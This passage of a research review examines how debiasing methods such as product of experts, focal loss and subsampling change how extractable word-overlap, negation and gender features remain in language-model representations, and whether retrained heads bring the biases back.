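A main model trained with product of experts should be less confident when a pair has overlap, even if the evidence for entailment is as strong as in a pair without it. An ordinary model would ideally output 99% for both pairs, so its predictions would give no sign of overlap. The product-of-experts model has to detect overlap to lower its confidence by the right amount. If its classification head is linear, the vector the head receives must already contain information about overlap in some form. Real pairs also differ in difficulty, so a score of 92% wouldn't identify overlap by itself.

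This effect vanishes if overlap and the robust features are independent given the label. That means that among entailed pairs, knowing whether there is overlap says nothing about the other evidence, and the same is true among the rest. If s stands for the robust features and b for the biased ones, then

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | s) p(y | b) / p(y)

Dividing by an accurate bias-only model, p(y | b), leaves p(y | s)/p(y), which doesn't depend on overlap. Suppose the two labels are equally common, the other evidence favours entailment by 11 to 1, and overlap, where present, favours it by a further 9 to 1. The whole input gives odds of 99 to 1 with overlap and 11 to 1 without. Dividing the odds with overlap by 9 makes them 11 to 1 as well, so the probability of entailment is 92% in both cases.

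| How overlap relates to the other evidence | Ordinary training: with / without overlap | Product of experts: with / without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| It adds nothing once the rest is known | 99% / 99% | 92% / 99% |
| It is independent of the rest, given the label | 99% / 92% | 92% / 92% |

In the independent case, only the ordinary model's predictions depend on overlap, because product of experts removes the dependence. The same method can therefore make a feature either useful or unnecessary for a model's predictions.

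Clark and colleagues use the independence assumption to justify product of experts. The method worked well on one of their artificial datasets, where the assumption held because the added token depended only on the label. The assumption fails in another dataset, where a second token marks the first as unreliable. There, the main model gave the label suggested by the first token an average of 22.5%, instead of the third that an unbiased model would give it. This is within the range the formula implies, which runs from about 6% if the rest of the text gives no evidence about the label to 33% if it settles the label completely.

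Clark and colleagues then let the main model adjust how much influence the bias-only model had on each example. The average probability rose to 34.5%, and that influence fell to almost zero wherever the first token was unreliable. This is direct evidence that compensation happens, although they measured it in the predictions and did not probe the vectors.

Independence prevents compensation only if the bias-only model's probabilities are also accurate. If the bias-only model gave entailment 95% instead of the correct 90% in the independent example, it would contribute odds of 19 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The main model would then compensate by giving entailment 84% with overlap and 92% without. Xiong and colleagues found that bias-only models for MNLI and FEVER give unreliable probabilities, so some compensation is likely in practice.

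### Does compensation fit the experiments?

The same reasoning extends to methods that reweight examples. For debiased focal loss with exponent γ, the ideal output is

p_m(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) (1 − p_b(y | x))^γ

The next table applies this to the case where entailment is 99% likely given the whole input, either way. For confidence regularisation, it shows the training target for a pair labelled as entailment.

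| Training method | With overlap | Without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 99% |
| Product of experts, or focal loss with γ = 1 | 92% | 99% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 55% | 99% |
| Focal loss, γ = 4 | 1.5% | 99% |
| Confidence regularisation | 61% | 91% |

A model that reached the ideal output for γ = 4 would be useless on high-overlap entailments, and real training presumably stops well short of it. But the evidence fits the predicted direction. Overlap became easier to extract when Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4. With TinyBERT as the bias-only model, focal loss also gave higher compression than product of experts on MNLI. In every comparison in Lyu and colleagues' replication, confidence regularisation raised compression more than reweighting or product of experts did.

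Compensation can also explain the focal-loss result for "!!". Whether "!!" was added depended only on the label, so it should be independent of the rest of the text given the label, and an accurate product of experts would cancel its effect. Focal loss at γ = 2, the usual setting, overcorrects. If the three labels are equally common and the rest of the text favours none of them, the ideal output for "neutral" is about 9% when "!!" is present and 27% when it is absent. "!!" would still be useful to the model, but as evidence against the label it used to indicate.

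Other results fit this explanation less well. With hand-chosen features in the bias-only model, Mendelson and Belinkov found the same overlap compression for focal loss and product of experts, and Joshi and colleagues found a higher score for product of experts. Confidence regularisation lowered overlap compression in Mendelson and Belinkov's SNLI experiment. Group-DRO had the highest overlap score in RoBERTa-large, although it has no bias-only model to compensate for. Group-DRO could have a similar effect if it gives difficult groups so much weight that overlap starts to count against entailment, but nobody has shown this.

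Subsampling is a bigger problem for the idea that the ideal output determines what a probe can extract. Balancing the labels at every level of overlap changes the ideal output from p(y | x) to one proportional to p(y | x)/p(y | b), which is also the ideal output for product of experts with an accurate bias-only model. The two methods should then have similar scores, but in RoBERTa-large they scored 3.6 and 4.2 for overlap, and 10.2 and 42.9 for "!!". An inaccurate bias-only model might explain some of the difference, but how training approaches its target probably matters too.

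### The order in which a network learns features

Recent theory gives some idea of how this can happen. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer ReLU network on a task where the correct label is the XOR of two inputs. A third input, the biased feature, is only correlated with the label. Unlike the number 2 in the LSTM experiment, it is irrelevant to the correct answer. The correlation depends on λ, the share of examples in which the biased feature points to the wrong label.

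Early in training, the biased feature's weight grows at a rate roughly proportional to ½ − λ. If λ is very small, the network learns this feature first and comes to depend on it completely. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this dependence suppresses the XOR signal, even when the network has as much data as it would normally need to learn XOR. In their simulations with a larger λ, the network eventually learned XOR but kept the biased feature in a separate set of neurons.

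How strongly it keeps the feature depends on the correlation that remains. In a simplified version with one neuron and no XOR signal, the weight settles at

√log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 1.48 when λ is 0.1 and 0.92 when λ is 0.3, and it approaches 0 as λ approaches 0.5. The decline fits the LSTM experiment, in which an irrelevant feature became harder to extract as its correlation with the label weakened.

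Subsampling brings λ to 0.5 before training starts, so little in the training data pushes the network to learn "!!". Product of experts and focal loss leave the biased examples in the data and rely on the bias-only model to offset them. Joshi and colleagues took both losses from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, which trains the bias-only model alongside the main one. If they did the same, the main model could have learned "!!" before the bias-only model was good enough to discourage it, and later training may not have erased it. Mendelson and Belinkov's results for overlap in MNLI give this explanation some support. With TinyBERT, training the two models together gave higher compression than training the bias-only model first. The difference was clear for product of experts but very small for focal loss.

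Some features are also easier for a network to learn than others, regardless of how well they correlate with the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They trained networks on data with two features. One predicted the label 90% of the time, and the other was less predictive but had a much stronger signal in the input. When that signal was strong enough, the networks relied more on the less predictive feature. A pair of exclamation marks in a fixed position is about as available as a text feature can be, which may be why a probe could still detect it accurately after subsampling.

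Reweighting the loss can also have more effect on when a network learns something than on what it has learned by the end of training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small image classifier on two common classes of digits and two that were ten times rarer. With the ordinary loss, it could tell the common classes apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With the rare classes weighted more heavily, it was learning all the distinctions at a similar pace by step 70. In their mathematical model, which is large enough to fit every training label, both losses lead to the same final outputs. This work concerns rare classes rather than biased features, but the same effect on timing could matter for fine-tuning, which is usually short. Joshi and colleagues, for example, trained for three epochs (passes through the data).

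Methods that aim for the same balance between groups can also produce different results. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares discarding examples from common groups, repeating examples from rare groups and giving rare groups more weight. Most methods behaved similarly, but increasing the weights made worst-group accuracy fall during training on MNLI. The paper's explanation is that this method gave too much weight to noisy examples in the rare groups.

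Subsampling differs from the other methods in one more way, which is that it leaves less data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the predictor p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its errors cost. A complicated predictor is worthwhile only if N is large enough for its better accuracy to repay the longer description. In tests on coloured digits, networks moved from simple features to more complex ones largely as this trade-off predicts.

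Composite features such as overlap combined with word order are complex in this sense. A subsampled dataset may be too small for a model to learn many of them, which would explain why overlap became only slightly easier to extract. Training another model on a random sample of the same size that keeps the original correlation would show how much of the difference comes from losing data.

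## Does the kind of bias explain the difference, or the kind of debiasing?

Orgad and colleagues left open why debiasing affects dataset bias and social bias differently. Mendelson and Belinkov always debiased their models by changing the loss, while Orgad and colleagues edited the training data and kept the ordinary loss. The two papers therefore differ in both the kind of bias and the kind of debiasing, so comparing them can't show which one matters.

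Joshi and colleagues describe Mendelson and Belinkov's models as trained on balanced data, but Mendelson and Belinkov balanced only the data for their probes.

The table covers studies that debiased a model during task training and then probed it. The last column compares each result with that of ordinary training.

| Study | Model | Task | Bias | Intervention | Feature deleted from the input? | Extractability |
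|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendelson and Belinkov | BERT | Inference, fact verification | Overlap, negation | Loss: bias-only model | No | Up in 46 of 50 comparisons |
| Lyu and colleagues | BERT | Inference, fact verification | Overlap, negation | Loss: bias-only model | No | Up in 21 of 21 |
| Joshi and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Inference | Overlap, negation | Loss: bias-only model or Group-DRO | No | Up |
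| Joshi and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Inference | Overlap, negation | Data: subsampling | No | Almost unchanged |
| Joshi and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Inference | "!!" | Loss: bias-only model or Group-DRO | No | From slightly up to far down |
| Joshi and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Inference | "!!" | Data: subsampling | No | Far down |
| Orgad and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | Occupation | Gender | Data: scrubbing | Mostly | Down |
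| Orgad and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | Occupation | Gender | Data: subsampling | No | No significant change |
| Orgad and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | Occupation | Gender | Data: oversampling | No | Up |
| Orgad and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | Coreference | Gender stereotype | Data: counterfactual augmentation | No | Down |
| Orgad and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | Coreference | Gender stereotype | Data: anonymisation | Names only | Slightly up |
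| Orgad and Belinkov | BERT | Occupation | Gender | Loss: detector | No | Down |
| Orgad and Belinkov | BERT | Sentiment | Race | Loss: detector | No | Down |
| Deng and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Loss: four methods | No | Almost unchanged (probe accuracy only) |

Among the language models, bias-only models appear only in the rows on dataset biases. Researchers deleted part of the feature only in rows on gender.

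This pattern is partly unavoidable because the kind of bias influences which kind of debiasing researchers choose. Researchers can delete "she" from a nurse's biography without changing the correct label, but if they delete "not" from a hypothesis, somebody has to label the pair again. Scrubbing therefore suits irrelevant features, while necessary features require a method that leaves the text unchanged.

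The scrubbing result is also the hardest to interpret, because part of the drop may come from the missing words rather than from a change in the model. Running the ordinary model and the model trained on scrubbed text on the same complete biographies would separate the two effects.

### Fine-tuning without debiasing

Comparing each pretrained model with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning avoids the problem of different interventions, because it involves no debiasing.

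| Property | Task | Does the correct label depend on it? | Compression, pretrained | Compression, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Inference (MNLI) | Often | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Negation | Inference (MNLI) | Often | 1.57 | 2.42 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | Inference (MNLI) | Hardly ever | 2.41 | 1.61 |
| Person's gender | Occupation | Hardly ever | 10.12 | 4.12 |
| Occupation's stereotypical gender | Coreference | No | 0.96 | 1.98 |

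The first four rows support the kind of bias as the explanation. Fine-tuning made overlap and negation, which matter to inference, easier to extract. It made gender harder to extract, and gender is close to irrelevant to a person's occupation. The nine general linguistic properties that Mendelson and Belinkov probed also became harder to extract after training on MNLI. Mean compression fell for all of them, including the swapped-words test shown in the table.

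Correlation with the label can't explain the contrast, because gender is correlated with occupation in the biographies just as overlap is correlated with entailment in MNLI. The choice of model doesn't seem to explain it either. The overlap scores come from BERT and the gender scores from RoBERTa, but Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that fine-tuning on the biographies also lowered gender compression in BERT.

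A more serious difficulty is that gender and overlap started at different levels. Pretrained RoBERTa's score for gender was nearly twice that of a random network (10.12 against 5.61), while pretrained BERT's score for overlap was only a little above random (1.9 against 1.4). The score for gender therefore had much more room to fall. A fair test would need a necessary feature that is already easy to extract before fine-tuning, or an irrelevant feature that is not yet easy to extract.

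### Gender in coreference

The last row doesn't fit a simple division between social and dataset biases. Training on coreference doubled the compression of gender stereotypes, although stereotypes are no more relevant to that task than gender is to predicting occupation.

Coreference does require a model to represent the gender of pronouns and of the people they might refer to. Without this, the model couldn't match "she" to Mary in "Mary told John that she was leaving". It doesn't need to know whether nurses are usually women, and a model that relies on that will make mistakes when the nurse is a man.

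The need for agreement may still strengthen the stereotype. A model that learns to compare a pronoun with each possible referent will also make that comparison for "the nurse", even when the text states no gender. If the training data more often pairs "nurse" with "she", treating the word as partly female will usually help. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with Veloso and Schütze's finding that factual and stereotypical gender rely on overlapping circuits.

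Counterfactual augmentation separates the two uses of gender. The added copies still require pronouns to agree with the people they refer to, but they weaken the link between gender and occupation. Stereotype compression fell while task performance rose slightly, so the model evidently didn't need the stereotype at its original strength. The probe tested only occupations, so it would take a second probe to show whether the gender of the pronouns themselves became easier or harder to extract. The necessity account predicts that it didn't become harder, because agreement still requires it.

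### Focal loss for gender and race

The closest thing to a matched comparison in text comes from two studies that used debiased focal loss with BERT, a linear probe and the same schedule of data blocks. Raising the loss's exponent, γ, made overlap easier to extract in Mendelson and Belinkov's experiment, but generally made gender and race harder to extract in Orgad and Belinkov's BLIND. Changing the loss therefore doesn't always make a feature easier to extract, and this is the strongest sign that the feature itself matters.

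The race experiment helps show which property of a feature affects whether debiasing makes it easier to extract. Orgad and Belinkov took the sentiment labels from emojis and selected 100,000 tweets so that 70% of the "happy" ones were in African American English and 70% of the "sad" ones were in mainstream American English. Since the selection created this correlation, it is a dataset bias as well as a social one. Race became harder to extract after debiasing, whereas it should have become easier if a correlation's origin in the dataset were enough to make a feature more extractable. This is the result one would expect if the deciding property is the feature's relevance to the label.

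Orgad and Belinkov suggest instead that the results differ because Mendelson and Belinkov modelled the biased features explicitly, while BLIND uses gender, race or the model's success as a stand-in for bias. This can't be the whole answer, because the highest overlap scores on MNLI came from debiasing with TinyBERT, which had no description of the bias.

The methods also differ in how they weight examples. A bias-only model predicts the task's label, so an example's weight depends on whether its label fits the bias. With the gender detector, a biography that is obviously about a woman loses weight whether she is a nurse or a surgeon.

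This changes what the main model should ideally learn. Suppose nurse and surgeon are the only occupations, and a biography makes nurse 80% likely whether its subject is a woman or a man. A bias-only model that sees only gender gives nurse 90% for women and 10% for men. With γ = 1, the ideal probability of nurse for a woman's biography is then

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

| Training method | Woman: ideal probability of nurse | Man: ideal probability of nurse |
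|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 80% |
| Focal loss with a gender detector | 80% | 80% |
| Focal loss with a bias-only model that predicts occupation from gender | 31% | 97% |

The gender detector multiplies the weights of both occupations by the same number, which cancels out. The bias-only model makes gender useful as evidence against the stereotype, so training would favor keeping it in the main model. No experiment has tested this derivation, but it implies that the same loss could make gender harder or easier to extract, depending on what the second classifier predicts.

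BLIND's other detector is harder to reconcile with this argument, because it predicts whether the main model will succeed, so its weights do depend on the label. On the biographies, it gave the correct answer a probability above 0.5 for 95% of the examples that the main model classified correctly, but for only 33% of those it got wrong. It therefore mostly reduced the weight of examples that the model had already learned, much as a bias-only model does, yet gender still became harder to extract. This may be because the detector responds to anything that makes an example easy, so it doesn't push the model specifically against gender.

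Some of the lower scores in the BLIND trend could also come from models that had learned less overall. Orgad and Belinkov tried values of γ up to 16, and accuracy tended to fall as γ rose until training collapsed. Probing the same models for a property unrelated to gender would show whether the drop in scores was specific to gender.

### Balancing the data

Researchers have applied subsampling to both dataset and social biases. It left compression almost unchanged for overlap and negation, and made no significant difference for gender. The clear contrast between the two kinds of bias disappears when the intervention is roughly the same. The loss-based methods that Joshi and colleagues tried gave higher scores than subsampling for both overlap and negation, so at least part of the rise for dataset biases seems to come from the method.

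But necessity alone doesn't explain these results. Subsampling made "!!" much harder to extract, and gender is about as irrelevant to occupation as "!!" is to inference. If irrelevance were enough, gender should also have become much harder to extract.

The difference may come from what the model learned in pretraining. RoBERTa learns a great deal about gender at that stage, since English pronouns depend on it. Pretraining provides much less reason to encode whether a sentence ends in two exclamation marks, although Joshi and colleagues report no score for the pretrained model that would confirm this. Balanced data removes a reason to learn a feature but doesn't penalise the model for retaining one it has already learned.

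Oversampling is a problem for every explanation based on a single cause. Like subsampling, it balances the biographies by gender, yet it left compression more than twice as high as subsampling did. Neither the kind of bias nor the choice between changing the data and changing the loss can explain that gap, because both are the same for the two methods.

The difference might come from how long the kept version of each model was trained. Orgad and colleagues trained for up to ten epochs and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. If a model memorises the repeated biographies quickly, its best version may come from an early epoch, before fine-tuning has removed much of the gender information learned in pretraining. Probing the model after every epoch would test this.

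### Gender in photographs

Image models provide some evidence on loss-based debiasing for gender. Deng and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, then trained a linear probe to predict whether the person was male. One of their methods, Learning from Failure, resembles using a bias-only model for text. It trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to examples that network classifies poorly.

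Probe accuracy was 93.2% after ordinary training and 90.6% after Learning from Failure. With three other loss-based methods, including GroupDRO, it ranged from 92.5% to 93.4%. None of these methods produced a rise like the one bias-only models caused for word overlap. But accuracy can stay nearly the same when compression changes a lot, and Deng and colleagues warn that uneven numbers of men and women and the correlation with hair colour also affect accuracy.

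They also calculated the squared distance between the average vectors of men and women with the same hair colour. It rose from 0.090 to 0.298 with Learning from Failure, although the probe had become slightly less accurate. The distance grows if all the vectors get longer, so the rise doesn't establish that gender became easier to extract. A compression probe on the same networks would be more informative.

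On the data side, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) subsampled two image collections, COCO and imSitu, to limit how much more often any label occurred with one gender than with the other. The correct labels then revealed less about the gender of the people in the images. The trained models' leakage of gender fell too, but more slowly. As with the biographies, making the data more balanced did not remove gender from the model to the same degree. This study measured leakage rather than compression, so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable.

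### A matched experiment

No published study appears to have applied the same interventions to a social and a non-social bias in the same model and task. Joshi and colleagues came closest by testing necessary and irrelevant features with several methods, but none of those features was a social attribute.

A suitable experiment could use short inference problems in which one premise contains both kinds of feature, such as "The doctor left her red car outside." The hypothesis determines whether each feature matters:

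| Feature | Irrelevant to the label | Necessary for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Person's gender | "The doctor has a car." | "The doctor is a man." |
| Car's colour | "The doctor has a car." | "The car is blue." |

Researchers would build a training set for each of the four cells, with the same correlation between feature and label in every set. For example, 90% of the premises with "her" might have one label in the gender sets, and 90% of those with "red" might have one label in the colour sets. The researchers would then train a fresh copy of the same pretrained model on each set with each method: ordinary training, subsampling, a detector for the feature, and product of experts or focal loss. For product of experts and focal loss, the bias-only model would receive only the gender or only the colour as input.

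The probes would need to use the same unedited sentences for every model, balanced for both the feature and the label. Gender and colour may also differ in how easy they are to extract from the pretrained model, so the comparison should include that model's score. The strength of debiasing matters too, so researchers could adjust γ until the models' predictions were equally unbiased. They could also compare subsampling with random sampling to the same size, to account for the lost data.

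If being social matters in itself, debiasing should affect gender and colour differently even when they are equally relevant to the label. If necessity matters, the two necessary features should stay easy to extract while the irrelevant ones become harder to extract. If all four features become easier to extract under product of experts but not under subsampling, that would suggest the debiasing method is responsible. The explanations can also combine. For example, necessity might keep extractability from falling while a bias-only model makes it rise.

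Researchers could fill the most obvious gap with a smaller experiment on existing data. They would train a bias-only model to predict occupation from gender alone, use it to debias BERT on the biographies, and repeat the gender probe. If gender became easier to extract, the original contrast between social and dataset bias would be due in large part to the choice of debiasing method. If gender became harder to extract, as it did in BLIND, there would be a considerably stronger case that the kind of bias explains the contrast.

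## Does it matter that a bias can still be extracted?

A classification head that gives no weight to gender will treat women and men alike, however much gender information the vectors contain. But people often reuse a trained model by replacing its head, adapting it to another task or continuing its training on new data, and any of these steps can bring back a bias that is still in the vectors. An extractable bias is therefore mainly a risk for later training, and is weaker evidence about what the model does now.

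### Retraining the head on biased data

Orgad and colleagues tested for this risk in their occupation models. They froze each fine-tuned model, discarded its classification head and trained a new one on the original biographies. They call debiasing superficial when it improves the predictions but leaves the bias in the representation, where a new head can use it again. The table gives three measures of bias before and after they replaced the head.

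| Training data for the vectors | Compression | Gap correlation | Summed gap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 2.39 → 2.48 | 9.45 → 9.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 2.02 → 1.99 | 4.93 → 5.24 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 1.60 → 2.16 | 1.22 → 8.37 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 2.15 → 2.59 | 8.32 → 10.91 |

Subsampling had produced the least biased predictions, but it also lost the most with the new head. About 84% of its advantage in sufficiency over ordinary training disappeared, though the subsampled model was still slightly less biased than the ordinary one on all three measures.

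Scrubbing held up much better. The gap correlation is weak evidence for this, because scrubbing had barely lowered it before. Sufficiency is more informative, because scrubbing had cut it by about half and nearly all of that improvement remained. The original biographies contain "he" and "she", so the new head should have been able to learn from them, but apparently it could not. This suggests that training on scrubbed text had changed the model itself, and that the low compression score doesn't come only from words missing from the probe's input.

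The oversampled model looked slightly less biased than the ordinary one before retraining, but it was more biased on all three measures afterwards. Someone who compared only the original predictions would therefore have preferred the model that became more biased.

### Why the bias comes back

An invented example shows how the same vectors can support both kinds of prediction. Suppose that nurses and surgeons are equally common, that 90% of nurses are women, and that 90% of surgeons are men. Suppose also that, among people with the same occupation, gender is unrelated to the rest of the biography. In one biography, everything except gender makes nurse twice as likely as surgeon.

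In balanced data, gender doesn't help predict occupation, so a head trained on it gives nurse a probability of 67%, or odds of 2 to 1, for both women and men. A head trained on the biased data multiplies those odds by 9 for a woman, making them 18 to 1, and divides them by 9 for a man, making them 2 to 9. If the vector reveals gender only some of the time, the head gives that information less weight. The table gives the average probability of nurse for women and men with this biography.

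| Head's training data | How often the vector reveals the right gender | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Always | 67% | 67% |
| Biased | Always | 95% | 18% |
| Biased | 90% of the time | 84% | 36% |
| Biased | 70% of the time | 71% | 59% |

The last two rows are close to the gender probe's accuracy on the ordinary and the scrubbed model. Hiding gender from the vectors limits how much bias any later head can learn, while balancing the data only affects the head trained on it. In this example, extractability limits how biased the model can be, and the head's training data determines how close the model comes to that limit.

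### Does compression predict how much bias returns?

In the averages for the four occupation models, ordering the models by compression also puts them in order of sufficiency and of summed gap after retraining. The gap correlation nearly follows the same order, with the scrubbed and subsampled models almost tied.

The prediction is less accurate for individual models. After retraining, compression explained 57% of the variation in sufficiency, up from 20%. The figure rose from 5% to 45% for the summed gap in true positive rates, and from 5% to 30% for the gap correlation. It rose for eight of the nine measures and fell only for the summed gap in false positive rates, from 35% to 5%. In DeBERTa, compression never explained more than 25% of the variation in any measure, even after retraining.

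A compression score also has to be read alongside the model's predictions. The subsampled and ordinary models had similar scores, but only one of them looked unbiased in its predictions. It is a warning sign when a model's predictions have improved much more than its compression score has fallen.

The result was clearer for coreference. After retraining, the F1 gap on WinoBias was 6.1 points for the ordinary model, 3.7 for the model trained with counterfactual augmentation (up from 2.3 before retraining), and 2.9 for the model trained with both augmentation and anonymisation. The two augmented models were the ones with low compression scores, and they kept most of their advantage. The model trained with anonymisation alone, which had slightly raised compression, was the most biased of the four, with a gap of 7.4. Compression explained 71% of the variation in the F1 gap, down from 82% before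 retraining.

These tests train the new head on the original biased data, which is close to a worst case. A company that keeps the debiased head, or trains a new one on balanced data, would not see the bias return in the same way. But Orgad and colleagues point out that other people may adopt a debiased model for a different task, and those people would have no reason to expect the bias.

### A new head for photographs

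Deng and colleagues ran a similar test on networks that recognise blond hair in CelebA. They froze the networks and trained new heads on the standard, biased data. In a separate experiment, they continued training the whole network in the ordinary way for 30 epochs. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. Just Train Twice first trains an ordinary model, then trains again with much more weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

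| Original training method | Original head | New head, biased data | Whole network, 30 more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 58.7% | 44.8% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 36.5% | 42.8% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% |

With its own head, GroupDRO was more than 40 points better than ordinary training, but the difference shrank to 0.7 points with a new head. The benefit didn't transfer to another task either. When Deng and colleagues used the frozen networks to predict whether a person was smiling, worst-group accuracy was 74.0% for GroupDRO and 74.2% for ordinary training.

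Deng and colleagues caution that a new head may do badly for reasons other than gender, such as how its training went. But another result suggests that the drop is linked to the gender information in the vectors. When they added a penalty to GroupDRO for separating men's and women's average vectors, the gender probe's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 72.2%, and worst-group accuracy with the new head rose from 40.7% to 64.1%.

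### The same vectors with a balanced head

When the new head was trained on balanced data instead, Deng and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy reached roughly 79% to 84% on all the networks they tested, including the ordinary one. A network that reaches 40% with one head can therefore reach about 80% with another, using the same vectors.

This is the idea behind last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then used it to test whether debiasing methods improve a model's features or only its head. They discarded a trained model's head and collected vectors for held-out examples, with equal numbers from every group. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on these vectors and averaged its weights over ten balanced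 samples.

One of their tests used Waterbirds, a set of images in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds over water. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and GroupDRO reached 90.6%. With a balanced head, ordinary training reached 91.1% and GroupDRO 90.0%. The best GroupDRO runs did not improve with a new head, so their original heads were already close to optimal. GroupDRO's advantage seems to lie mostly in the head, which would also explain why it vanished in the CelebA test when the head was replaced with a biased one.

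The pattern held for dataset and social biases in text. In MNLI, the spurious feature was negation in the hypothesis. In CivilComments, where the task was to detect toxic online comments, it was any mention of certain groups, such as women, Muslims or Black people. Across all six datasets, no debiasing method that Izmailov and colleagues tried improved on ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had balanced heads.

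These heads work even though the bias is still there. A linear classifier could identify the background from a Waterbirds model trained on unaltered images, with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. But training doesn't always preserve the spurious feature. In CelebA, gender became harder to predict from many of the models as they learned to recognise blond hair. Similarly, fine-tuning on biographies made gender harder to extract from RoBERTa.

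Last-layer retraining requires someone to know the bias and label it in the held-out data so that the groups can be balanced. It also requires vectors that contain good evidence for the task. Waterbirds easily meets this second requirement, since a network trained only on general photographs reached 88.2% with a balanced head. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns better features.

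### From extractable to used

The head tests leave open whether a model that encodes a bias more accessibly is also more likely to use it. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied this before any debiasing took place. They proposed that two things determine whether a model relies on a spurious feature s or on the target feature t, the one that really decides the label. One is the evidence against s in the training data, which they measured as the share of examples that contain s without t. The other is relative extractability:

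relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

Minimum description length (MDL) is the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels using Voita and Titov's online code. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature.

They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to encode. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which took 0.3 kilobits, the network learned to ignore the 2 even if only one training example in a thousand contained a 2 without a 1. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took 398 kilobits, the network kept relying on the 2 until the evidence against it was very strong.

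The same relation appeared in language models trained to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Lovering and colleagues built 20 training sets with different pairs of features. In one, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was an opening word such as "often". Across models including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, relative extractability and the amount of evidence both correlated significantly with whether the model relied on the target.

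Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with a kind of training that is now common for chatbots. Instead of learning correct labels, GPT-2 received a reward for each text it wrote. The reward was for positive text if the prompt contained the target feature and for negative text if it didn't. With no evidence against the spurious feature, GPT-2 earned more on prompts that separated the two features when the target was relatively easy to extract. Harder targets also required more evidence:

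| Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| A high score out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces near the start | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

The last column shows what share of the training prompts had to contain only the spurious feature before GPT-2 earned a high reward on such prompts. Results were mixed on prompts with only the target feature, which never occurred in training. Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which training had clearly failed, and they tested one pair of features at a time in small models.

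These findings may not apply to debiased models, for two reasons. First, Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by training all of a model's weights to detect the feature. Their score reflects how easily fine-tuning can pick up a feature, while the compression scores for word overlap and gender reflect how easily a linear probe can read one from fixed vectors. Second, the prediction depends on the ratio between the extractability of the bias and that of the features that really decide entailment. Mendelson and Belinkov showed that debiasing makes word overlap easier to extract, but not what it does to those other features. If those features became easier to extract by the same factor, the ratio would stay the same.

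### How much data it takes to give up a shortcut

Marty and colleagues derive a more exact version of this relation from their formula L(p) + N × D(p), the cost of describing a predictor plus the cost of its errors on N examples. A network should switch from a shortcut to a robust predictor when their totals are equal, which happens at

N* = (L_robust − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_robust)

They also estimate L with an online code, as the number of extra bits the code uses before the network has learned the feature. L is therefore small for a feature that takes few examples to learn.

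Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortcut takes 1,000 bits to encode and the robust predictor takes 5,000, but that the shortcut's errors require 0.2 more bits per label than the robust predictor's. The network should switch from the shortcut to the robust predictor at 4,000/0.2 = 20,000 examples. If earlier training has made the shortcut more accessible, so that it takes only 500 bits, the switch comes at 22,500 examples. If that training has instead reduced the robust predictor to 3,000 bits, the switch comes at 10,000. In this example, making the robust feature easier to learn moves the switch more than making the shortcut easier to learn does.

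Marty and colleagues tested the formula by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was low or high, with the digit's colour as a shortcut that usually gave the right answer. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks started from random weights, and the theory assumes that each predictor uses a separate set of features, so the close fit may not carry over to fine-tuned language models.

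In a second version of the task, the pictures carried small watermarks that predicted the label very well, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. The networks relied on the shape of the digit when they had moderate amounts of data, but on the watermarks when they had more. Low extractability can therefore delay reliance on a bias without preventing it, if the bias is predictive enough and there is plenty of data.

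### Debiasing can move a model to another bias

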